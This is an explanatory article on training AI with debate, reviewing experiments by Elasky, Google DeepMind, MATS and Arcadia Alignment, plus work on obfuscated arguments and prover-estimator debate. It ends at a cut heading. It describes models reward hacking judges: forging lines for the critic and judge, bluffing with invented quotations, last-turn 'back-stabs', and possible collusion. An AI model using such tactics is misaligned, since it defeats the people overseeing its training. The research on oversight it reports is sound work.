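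The update also casts doubt on whether judges check what the critic tells them. The recall of the larger Qwen pair's judge (roughly, how often it recognised what it should have) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must arise because critics are wrong more often on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although its prompt told it to verify the answer for itself. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the same judge did its own checking in 98% of the debates it judged correctly. However, a judge could write out a check and still let the critic decide what it looks for.

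In every pair, the judge came from the same model family as the proposer and critic. This may have made the critic's arguments easier for the judge to follow, but the judge may also have shared the critic's blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more of the same mistakes, which supports the second possibility. Elasky and colleagues also think it is the more likely one. They promised to test judges and critics from different families within days, but the updated post contains no such results.

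The most important objection is that a critic free to agree may not be debating. The reader who questioned macro-F1 called the procedure "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, and argued that research on overseeing stronger models needs the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial. Their prompts described it as a collaborative review in which both sides could win, an arrangement that Irving and colleagues warned could lead to collusion.

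For future training, Elasky and colleagues propose rewards that set the proposer and critic against each other when they disagree. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong. The critic would still have a reason to report a flaw it could prove. But without ground truth, the judge would have to decide whether an agreeing pair was wrong, with no objection from the critic to consider.

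## Google DeepMind's test of debate as a training method

The critics that Elasky and colleagues used had not trained on debates, so they had no incentive to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a critic that did have this incentive. Their experiment, which appeared in August 2026, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and, as a critic, to attack its own solutions, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without the critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its mathematics got worse. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept the accuracy it had gained. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and the method worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

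### How the game works

The paper calls the solver Alice and the critic Bob. Both are the same policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, given different prompts. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights never change. The problems come from a proprietary dataset and resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

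The basic game, labelled AB, has four steps.

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently.
4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of the eight votes in Alice's favour. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*.

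Eight votes give a finer and steadier reward than one, although they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

A longer version, ABA, lets Alice answer the critique before the judge votes, and her rebuttal receives the same reward as her solution. In the baseline, labelled A, the judge sees Alice's solution with no critique, which is ordinary RLAIF. As an upper reference, the researchers also trained a policy on a verifiable reward, based on whether the final answer matched the answer key. In the baseline and debate runs, they used the answer key only for measurement.

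Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Going over the limit reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to Alice's solution or to either player's private reasoning.

Training one model in two roles requires a way to tell which turn was responsible for the reward. For each problem, the software picked one turn at random and generated everything before it once. It then sampled several versions of that turn, continued the game from each one to a verdict, and compared the rewards. In the AB game, about half of each batch therefore trained Alice and the rest trained Bob.

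The judge, Flash Lite, was only slightly weaker than the policy. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when answering them itself, and the policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose this setup to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of a model to train the next. Commit-first judging would work poorly here, because a judge that accepts only its own answer would reject correct answers to about a third of the problems.

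As in the original proposal, the opponent is used only in training, and a deployed system would use only Alice's first answer. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would regard the protocol as working even if Bob lies, provided that Alice's first answers become correct and well aligned.

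### A measure that catches both kinds of hacking

In a debate, the judge can fail in two directions. Alice may persuade it to accept wrong answers, or Bob may persuade it to reject correct ones. The false-positive rate captures only the first failure, so Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects, then

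MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The invented policy from the first section wrote 200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. Applied to that example, the formula gives these values.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 190 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 0.44 |
| After the writer hacks the judge | 190 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 0.07 |
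| After a critic hacks the judge | 20 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the MCC shows that the judge has become almost useless, even though a false-positive rate of only 5% would look excellent on its own. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in the MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

### What happened without a critic

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose at first, soon peaked and then declined.

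The transcripts show that Alice learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare that the problem was flawed. The most common trick was to write lines for the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

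One of these solutions concerned a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of the pile in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 was always the first letter typed after lunch. The order then depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the others are done. The correct answer is 704. After her solution, Alice wrote a passage in which Bob checks each step and finds no flaws, and another in which the judge finds the logic clean. The real judge retraced Alice's steps, repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted the answer.

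The baseline had no Bob, but the prompt for Alice warns of an opponent called Bob, which probably gave the policy the idea of writing Bob's lines. A policy trained under other prompts might find a different trick. In debate, a forged endorsement from Bob would help Alice little, because the judge reads Bob's real critique immediately after it.

### What changed with a critic

With Bob in the game, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but did not develop the other tricks seen in the baseline.

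In one successful debate, under a 100-word limit, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of a product of ratios. The solution depended on when a cubic equation has three positive roots. Alice used a condition that is necessary for this but not sufficient, and got a minimum of about 15.86 instead of the true 15.97 or so. Bob objected that at the value Alice had chosen, the cubic has only one real root, so her minimum can't occur. The judge ruled against Alice. An error this small would be easy to miss without Bob's objection, which took only a few sentences.

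Not all of Bob's critiques were this good. Some pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, and these convinced the judge. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, and these sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Early in training Bob often conceded that a solution was right. By the end Bob rarely did, even though the default prompt said to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. A second prompt told Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never endorse a solution. Training produced the same behaviour under both prompts, because conceding gives the point to Alice.

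A win rate can stay steady while both players improve at the same speed, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and each version of Bob against different versions of Alice. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After those points, neither showed consistent progress, and there were no clear cycles in which each player keeps changing strategy to beat the other's latest one. Accuracy on the held-out problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through.

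### The 45% figure, and why stability matters more

The highest accuracy that each method reached on the held-out problems was as follows.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with debate | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Answer key | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Peak accuracy was 0.7263 with the judge alone, 0.7474 with a critic added, and 0.7730 when the answer key replaced the judge. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors (0.0211 of 0.0467).

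That percentage is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, the share recovered would be 23%. The answer-key figure comes from a single training run, the figure without a critic from three, and the figure with a critic from four. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

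The stability of debate matters more than the two-point gain. The researchers found each peak by checking accuracy against the answer key throughout training. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, which in the baseline was still rising while accuracy fell, so they would have no signal to stop at 72.6%. They would probably train past the peak and deploy a worse model that appeared better. With debate, stopping late loses little accuracy, so the developer can expect to end up near the peak without knowing where it was.

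However, Alice changed less with each step in debate than in the baseline, which weakens the comparison because slower learning alone would delay hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The paper reports no baseline run at the lower learning rate. The best evidence that Bob made a difference is that accuracy in debate held steady for more than half of the run after Alice stopped improving, whereas in the baseline it declined soon after its peak.

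### Why tricks spread more easily than skill

Hacking also set in faster when Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only 20% of the problems. When the answer key provided the reward, the policy did much better on the training problems than on new ones, a common sign of overfitting. This gap was much smaller when the judge provided the reward.

The likely explanation is that what the policy learns about persuasion carries over to new problems more easily than what it learns about mathematics. A phrase that sways the judge tends to work on every problem, whereas a method that solves one geometry problem may be useless for the next. Kenton and colleagues warn that even a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour everywhere. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors following a common rule change the direction of training,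 while errors peculiar to single questions mostly cancel out.

### A weaker judge needs a longer debate

A judge that can solve most problems itself may not need the debaters much. To test a judge that has to rely on them, the researchers turned off Flash Lite's reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words.

The weakened judge deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly with a critique and a rebuttal. Accuracy was lowest with no critic and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the policy trained by the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the rebuttal had not helped.

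The weakened judge with a rebuttal started from a lower MCC than the normal judge with a critique, but the two declined at similar rates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poor judge slows the policy's learning. If so, that is another reason not to choose a judge only by its score on a fixed test.

Facing a judge that barely checked anything, Bob relied on bluffing. Bob's critiques contained invented quotations from Alice's solution and false claims that Alice had misread the problem, written in bold or capital letters. The valid critiques mostly pointed out copying mistakes. In the rebuttal, Alice responded with more capitals and with accusations against Bob. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides, and Alice's first answers improved. That may be enough for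 a developer who keeps only Alice's first answer, but it gives less support to the original theory, in which debate works because the players expose what is false.

### Players told to mislead

The researchers also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad instructions. They told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in each solution, reach a wrong final answer and deceive the judge. Alice did so at first, though sometimes clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

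Training mostly erased the effect of the prompt. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to a peak similar to the one under normal instructions, with or without a critic. Late in training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because a wrong answer is harder to defend than a right one, so following the prompt earned less reward. Debate again kept the judge more reliable than the baseline did.

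With the weakened judge, the researchers also gave Bob a misleading prompt to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. Bob invented arithmetic errors that the judge believed, and training did not stop this behaviour. This made the judge's verdicts less accurate, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in a normal debate.

The misleading prompt slowed reward hacking in one case, with the weakened judge and no critic. Alice spent roughly the first fifth of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

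This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say. Training can easily override a prompt, because the policy can already solve the problems and only has to stop following an instruction. A model that had developed a tendency to deceive during earlier training might behave differently, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

### Remedies that failed

Debate takes more compute than training a single player, so the researchers looked for simpler alternatives. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to be convinced by a wrong one. Instead, the policy hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, even though both gave the same total number of judgements. Comparing solutions trained the policy more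 efficiently to produce whatever the judge preferred, and those preferences depended on more than correctness. This was a preliminary test with no held-out problems.

Another was to make Alice write the solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the formatting rules diverted the policy's effort from the mathematics.

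Two changes to the debate also failed in preliminary runs. Allowing draws gave results similar to the baseline or worse, as did using an existing model as the critic without training it alongside Alice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to learn together with Alice, though this is tentative because the paper gives few details of these runs. The conclusion need not contradict Elasky and colleagues, whose untrained critics helped some judges, because the answers in that experiment came from a model that nobody was training to get past the critic. A policy under training can learn the weaknesses of an unchanging critic as it learns the judge's.

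### The difficulty of convincing a judge of the truth

Bob's reward levelled off early. The researchers wanted to know whether Bob couldn't find more errors or couldn't get the judge to act on them. They trained Bob on solutions from a version of Alice that no longer changed, using the answer key in two ways.

In one experiment, Bob acted as the judge and earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. Bob learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the policy could tell good solutions from bad. In the other experiment, Bob earned a reward only when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading Bob's argument, and progress was slow.

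The main obstacle therefore seems to be persuading the judge rather than a lack of knowledge. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy for Bob to learn which arguments work, or the judge may rarely change its first impression. The researchers haven't established which. The second task is also harder than Bob's usual one, because Bob must support Alice when the answer is right and refute the answer when it is wrong. In an ordinary debate, Bob always argues against the answer and can win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. This judge seemed hard to persuade, whereas the larger Qwen judge in Elasky's experiment seemed to adopt the critic's view too readily. Judges may differ so much in how readily they defer to a critic that a developer would have to test each pairing of judge and critic.

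The judge's task is also harder because the researchers defined a correct solution by its final answer, not its reasoning. As with Elasky's olympiad problems, a bad step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This removes part of the saving that debate is meant to provide.

### Word limits and other costs

In the first runs, Bob had no word limit. The critiques grew much longer, and Bob was soon winning on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that accuracy collapsed. This is to be expected, since Alice learns nothing when correct and incorrect solutions both lose.

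They attribute Bob's advantage partly to the order of play. Alice must write a solution that withstands any attack, whereas Bob reads the solution before choosing his attack. Some advantage for Bob is useful because it forces Alice to be very convincing. But the transcripts also contained a lot of bluster, including bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw.

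The word limits kept this under control. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The runs don't show how far above 150 words the limit could go before the game failed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. The critic did so in a similar experiment with open-weight models, described in the next section.

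A word limit restricts careful explanation as much as padding, and some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The limit probably does little harm in contest mathematics, where one bad step often ruins the answer. It could do much more harm in a review of a large program or a long research report, which are closer to the tasks for which developers need model judges.

The experiment covered only mathematics, so it is unknown whether debate would help with such tasks. When a question has no definite answer, a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. The researchers propose to measure this by training with small models and using a stronger judge, which takes no part in the training, as a stand-in for the truth.

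The researchers also don't know why debate keeps the judge reliable, or why accuracy stops improving before it reaches the level of the answer-key run. Debate needs more training steps than the baseline. If one model plays both roles, the two kinds of learning may interfere with each other, but using separate models would double the memory required. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary.

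The last assumption is that the players really compete. If both came to prefer fooling the judge to winning, they could collude, and the verdicts would be meaningless. Kenton and colleagues rely on starting with a model that isn't misaligned enough to collude, then training it so that the players gain nothing by cooperating.

### Would it work on much stronger models?

The gap between Flash and Flash Lite is small compared with the gap that debate may eventually have to bridge. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align superintelligent AI, argued about this for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange. Yudkowsky suggested that aligning a superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving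 strongly disagreed.

Yudkowsky's reasons appear in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. It argues that AI progress won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals, and that methods like today's would very probably give it the wrong ones, with human extinction the expected result. It also stresses that AI systems may stay near human level only briefly. In the board game Go, they went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. These arguments are about current methods in general. Applied to debate, they imply that success with a judge almost as able as the policy is weak evidence that debate would work with a policy far more able than any judge, and that there may be little time to study the cases in between.

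Irving accepts some of this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes a podcast on AI, he said that no current method of using models to supervise one another is sure to work at scale. He expects conditions to change abruptly once models pass human level, and he distrusts the assumption that good behaviour will carry over. Sparrow, a model he had worked on at DeepMind, was trained to answer factual questions without being racist, but it readily wrote racist poems when the team taught it to write poetry.

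He gave a similar warning about weak judges. A Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns to beat that opponent but becomes a bad player, and loses heavily to a strong one. Kenton and colleagues think judges are similar, and suspect that strong enough optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. They propose a critic that improves along with the policy.

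Irving described an obstacle that a better critic may not remove. When he was at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to present a long, complicated, false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could then ask where it was. Irving calls these obfuscated arguments and says that nobody has a good solution. They could defeat any method in which a model has to explain its work to a weaker judge, because the model may be much better at building a case for a claim than at finding the evidence against it. In the Google experiment, one of Bob's prompts covered a mild form of this problem with an instruction to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking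 if Bob could find no error.

Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about what further work could achieve. He thinks that researchers can describe such obstacles mathematically, reproduce them in small experiments, and learn which training methods overcome them before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also hopes that training has what he calls a good basin of attraction, meaning that if a model behaves well enough when it starts to supervise its successors, each generation might correct the errors of the last. He concedes that small amounts of reward hacking could instead grow from one generation to the next, and that some training methods may have no good outcome to reach.

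Irving said safer methods might also be two to ten times slower, which companies in a race would be reluctant to accept. He therefore wants AI development to slow down now, and *The Problem* also calls for an aggressive policy response. Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years, which would leave little time for the research he has in mind. He said current models can keep up an adversarial argument for only a few turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can debate for hours. The longest debates in the Google experiment had three turns.

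## Smaller experiments in training or selecting models to win debates

Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to at most 150 words. In 2026, two researchers on MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, ran a similar experiment that allowed the critic several times as many words, and the critic overpowered the judge. The model that wrote the answers still got better at mathematics.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

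The MATS team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions with known answers. The model played both the proposer, who wrote a solution, and the critic, who attacked it. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether the solution was right. Two-turn debates ended with the critique. In four-turn debates, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Each turn could be up to 768 tokens long, or 500 to 600 words.

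Two other runs had no critic. In one, the reward came from the answer key, and the team expected this run to give an upper bound on performance. In the other, the judge saw only the proposer's case, as in consultancy, and the team expected a lower bound.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs, and both forms of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling. With Qwen3-30B as the judge instead of Llama, the four runs were hard to tell apart. Qwen3-30B could mark solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could do little to improve its marking.

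Meanwhile, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps in four-turn debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also became less accurate, but more slowly and by a smaller amount. The transcripts show that the critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In four-turn debates it learned a tactic the team calls a "back-stab", in which it agreed with the solution at first, then declared it incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

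The team blames two features of the game. The critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no reason to admit that a solution is correct, and it also speaks last. The basic Google game had both features, and its critic also stopped conceding, but its judge stayed reliable for much longer. The features may be harmful only when the critic can bluster or the judge is weak. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters more.

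The team suggests penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both players make their final statements at the same time. It had tested neither idea. The penalty has a weakness, because only the judge can decide which criticisms are baseless, and the critic has already fooled that judge. The team is unsure whether these changes would produce a sound game or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

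### How answers can improve while the judge gets worse

An invented example shows how a judge that rejects good work could still train a model to do better work.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 50% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 74% | 35% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 15 points |

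Late in training, this judge is wrong about two solutions in three. But the training algorithm compares each solution only with others to the same problem, and a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. Training therefore continues to favour correct solutions, though less strongly because the difference in reward is smaller. If the critic won every time, the difference would disappear, which is roughly what happened in the Google runs without a word limit.

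A developer who intends to keep only the proposer's first answer could accept a judge like this, but would find it hard to know when to stop. The proposer's win rate falls whether the critic is bluffing or has become better at finding real mistakes, and the developer can't tell which is happening without some questions that have known answers.

The MATS results are tentative. Each comes from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The team also didn't train the proposer against a fixed critic, so the experiment can't show whether training the critic helped.

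### Selecting solutions instead of training a model

In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined that question without training, using best-of-N selection to imitate training pressure on each player separately.

Suppose the proposer writes two solutions to a problem and the critic writes three critiques of each. After every critique, the judge estimates the chance that the solution is correct.

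| | Judge's score with no critic | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With no critic, selection keeps the wrong solution. An ordinary critic is equally likely to produce any of the three critiques, so each solution gets its average score, and selection keeps the correct one. A critic under strong pressure picks the most damaging critique, so each solution gets its lowest score. Selection still keeps the correct solution, so the stronger critic is no better than the ordinary one here. It would be worse if a baseless critique had lowered the judge's score for the correct solution to 0.05, because the lowest score would then favour the wrong solution, while the average would still favour the correct one.

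The experiment also used intermediate amounts of pressure. If a pool has *N* solutions and the one in question ranks *r*-th from the bottom, the chance that best-of-*n* selects it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The chance that a solution is selected as the best of *n* draws is the chance that none of the draws beats it, minus the chance that every draw is worse than it. The top solution in a pool of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. One pool is therefore enough to calculate the effect of any amount of selection pressure on the proposer, and the same formula with the ranking reversed gives the effect for the critic.

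Generating the pools still cost about $500 per question. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them with a one-word verdict, and the score was its probability of answering "yes". The main test had only 28 questions, which Arcadia Alignment chose because Sonnet usually, but not always, got them wrong. They came from LiveCodeBench, from ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles) and from miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. The judge could not run the programs or the proof checker.

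### What the critic and the rebuttal added

Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On programming, it lowered accuracy while the judge's scores rose, which is reward hacking. Adding a critic countered this on both programming and Lean, where the selected solutions received lower scores from the judge but were correct more often.

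A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and helped the proposer win more often. Arcadia Alignment doesn't say why. A judge that can't run the proof checker may struggle to tell a true statement about what a line of Lean does from a confident false one, which would give a dishonest defence an advantage.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured whether the judge correctly judged a given answer, while Arcadia Alignment measured whether the answer that survived selection was correct. A rebuttal can improve the ranking of solutions to one problem without making the judge's verdicts more accurate overall, as happened with the invented judge in the earlier table.

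To check whether debate helped only because the models wrote more, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet solve the problems again with a thinking allowance as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still gave higher accuracy than extra thinking on programming and the puzzles. On Lean, extra thinking did better, so a developer with a fixed budget would have done better to use it on the proofs themselves than on debate.

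The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right. On the programming questions, letting the judge reason before its verdict raised accuracy when there was no critic but made little difference when there was one.

### Does the critic have to improve?

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than an ordinary one, made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three sets of tasks. Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that a better critic is useless, because the experiment could have missed a small benefit. As it selected harder among critiques, fewer of them determined the result and the estimate became noisier.

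A follow-up analysis in a comment on the post found that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique had very little effect, except on programming with a rebuttal. Much of the critic's value may therefore come from getting many opinions on each solution. Generating 50 critiques of every answer is usually impractical in training, so an ordinary critic may help less there than it did in this experiment.

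Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because the chosen critiques contained numerical counterexamples. One question asked for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single sample in the question. A weak critique checked a few small cases, concluded that the formula matched them all "accidentally", and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger one gave the true answer for two arms of length 1 as 4, compared with 6 from the formula, and brought the score down to zero.

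The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the two ends. Every further attempt takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other end, so reaching it takes two more attempts on average, for a total of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 steps. The critique was right that the formula failed, but its own figure was also wrong. Its specific, confident counterexample persuaded the judge, which evidently didn't check the arithmetic. A critic under training could learn to supply such figures whether or not the solution was wrong, much as the MATS critic learned to condemn everything.

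Other evidence suggests that the critic does need to keep learning. In the Google team's preliminary runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic and a writer against each other on open-ended writing and code, and report that critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. Their method still verifies some of the output, which may leave the critic less scope for baseless objections.

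These findings can be reconciled, because best-of-N selection treats each question separately and so can't discover a trick on one question and apply it to the next. Training can reinforce such a trick across questions, as when the Google policy learned to write its opponent's lines in nearly every solution. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for mild selection but not for training. Arcadia Alignment likewise suspects that its selection was too weak to show the benefit of a better critic. A direct test would train the same proposer against a fixed critic and against one that learns, with several random seeds for each.

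### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All these critics could in principle find the mistakes they were looking for, but neither debater can find the flaw in the kind of obfuscated argument that Irving described. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) explained how a dishonest debater can produce such arguments almost mechanically. The debater supports its answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains a false step, but even the debater who made it doesn't know which one.

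Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. An honest opponent can run a quick test that proves the number has factors. But to say which of the two claims is false, the opponent would have to know where the factors lie, and finding them is too hard for either debater. Splitting the range again and again brings the opponent no closer to the error, unlike in the earlier example about counting primes, where Bob could always check a half for himself.

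The judge can't distrust every long argument with no visible flaw, because many sound arguments look the same. A dishonest critic can claim that a correct proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in a sound argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and saw no way to tell these from honest arguments.

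### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the honest side to win without finding the flaw in its opponent's argument. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
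3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim is the next one to break down.
4. After a set number of rounds, a human judge decides whether the last, small claim is true.

In the final round, Alice's reward is

*s* × (*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability, *v* is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and *s* is +1 if Alice said that *p* was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, the comparison is between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability that his figures for its parts imply, so Bob also loses if he contradicts himself. The rewards grow from round to round, so that exposing Bob late in the debate outweighs anything he gained earlier.

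Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can express this by giving each subclaim a probability of 90% and the whole argument a probability of zero. If Alice picks one subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her expected gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. Her only reliable reward is then a small one at the start, which depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is, so she no longer benefits from lying.

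Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities good enough for this, on average over many questions, without needing far more computing power than Alice. Their bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so it is useful only when Alice breaks an argument into a few parts at a time.

The method also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments. If a proof has a hundred steps and every one must hold, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have only a small effect on the whole.

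The paper measures stability with a number, ρ. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most studies say so, and two thirds of them do. To overturn this majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If each supporting study has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong can't exceed 4ε, so ρ is 4. If only 50 studies out of 99 support the drug, one bad study is enough to reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 50. (The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A version from July 2026 corrects this.)

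The protocol does not need stability to be safe. When Alice's argument is fragile, it fails to reward her, whether or not she is right. It therefore doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, of telling a long, delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one, because both lose. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that conclusions from many noisy pieces of evidence may often have stable arguments and that mathematical proofs may not, in which case a proof checker such as Lean could handle the mathematics.

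### A first attempt to train it

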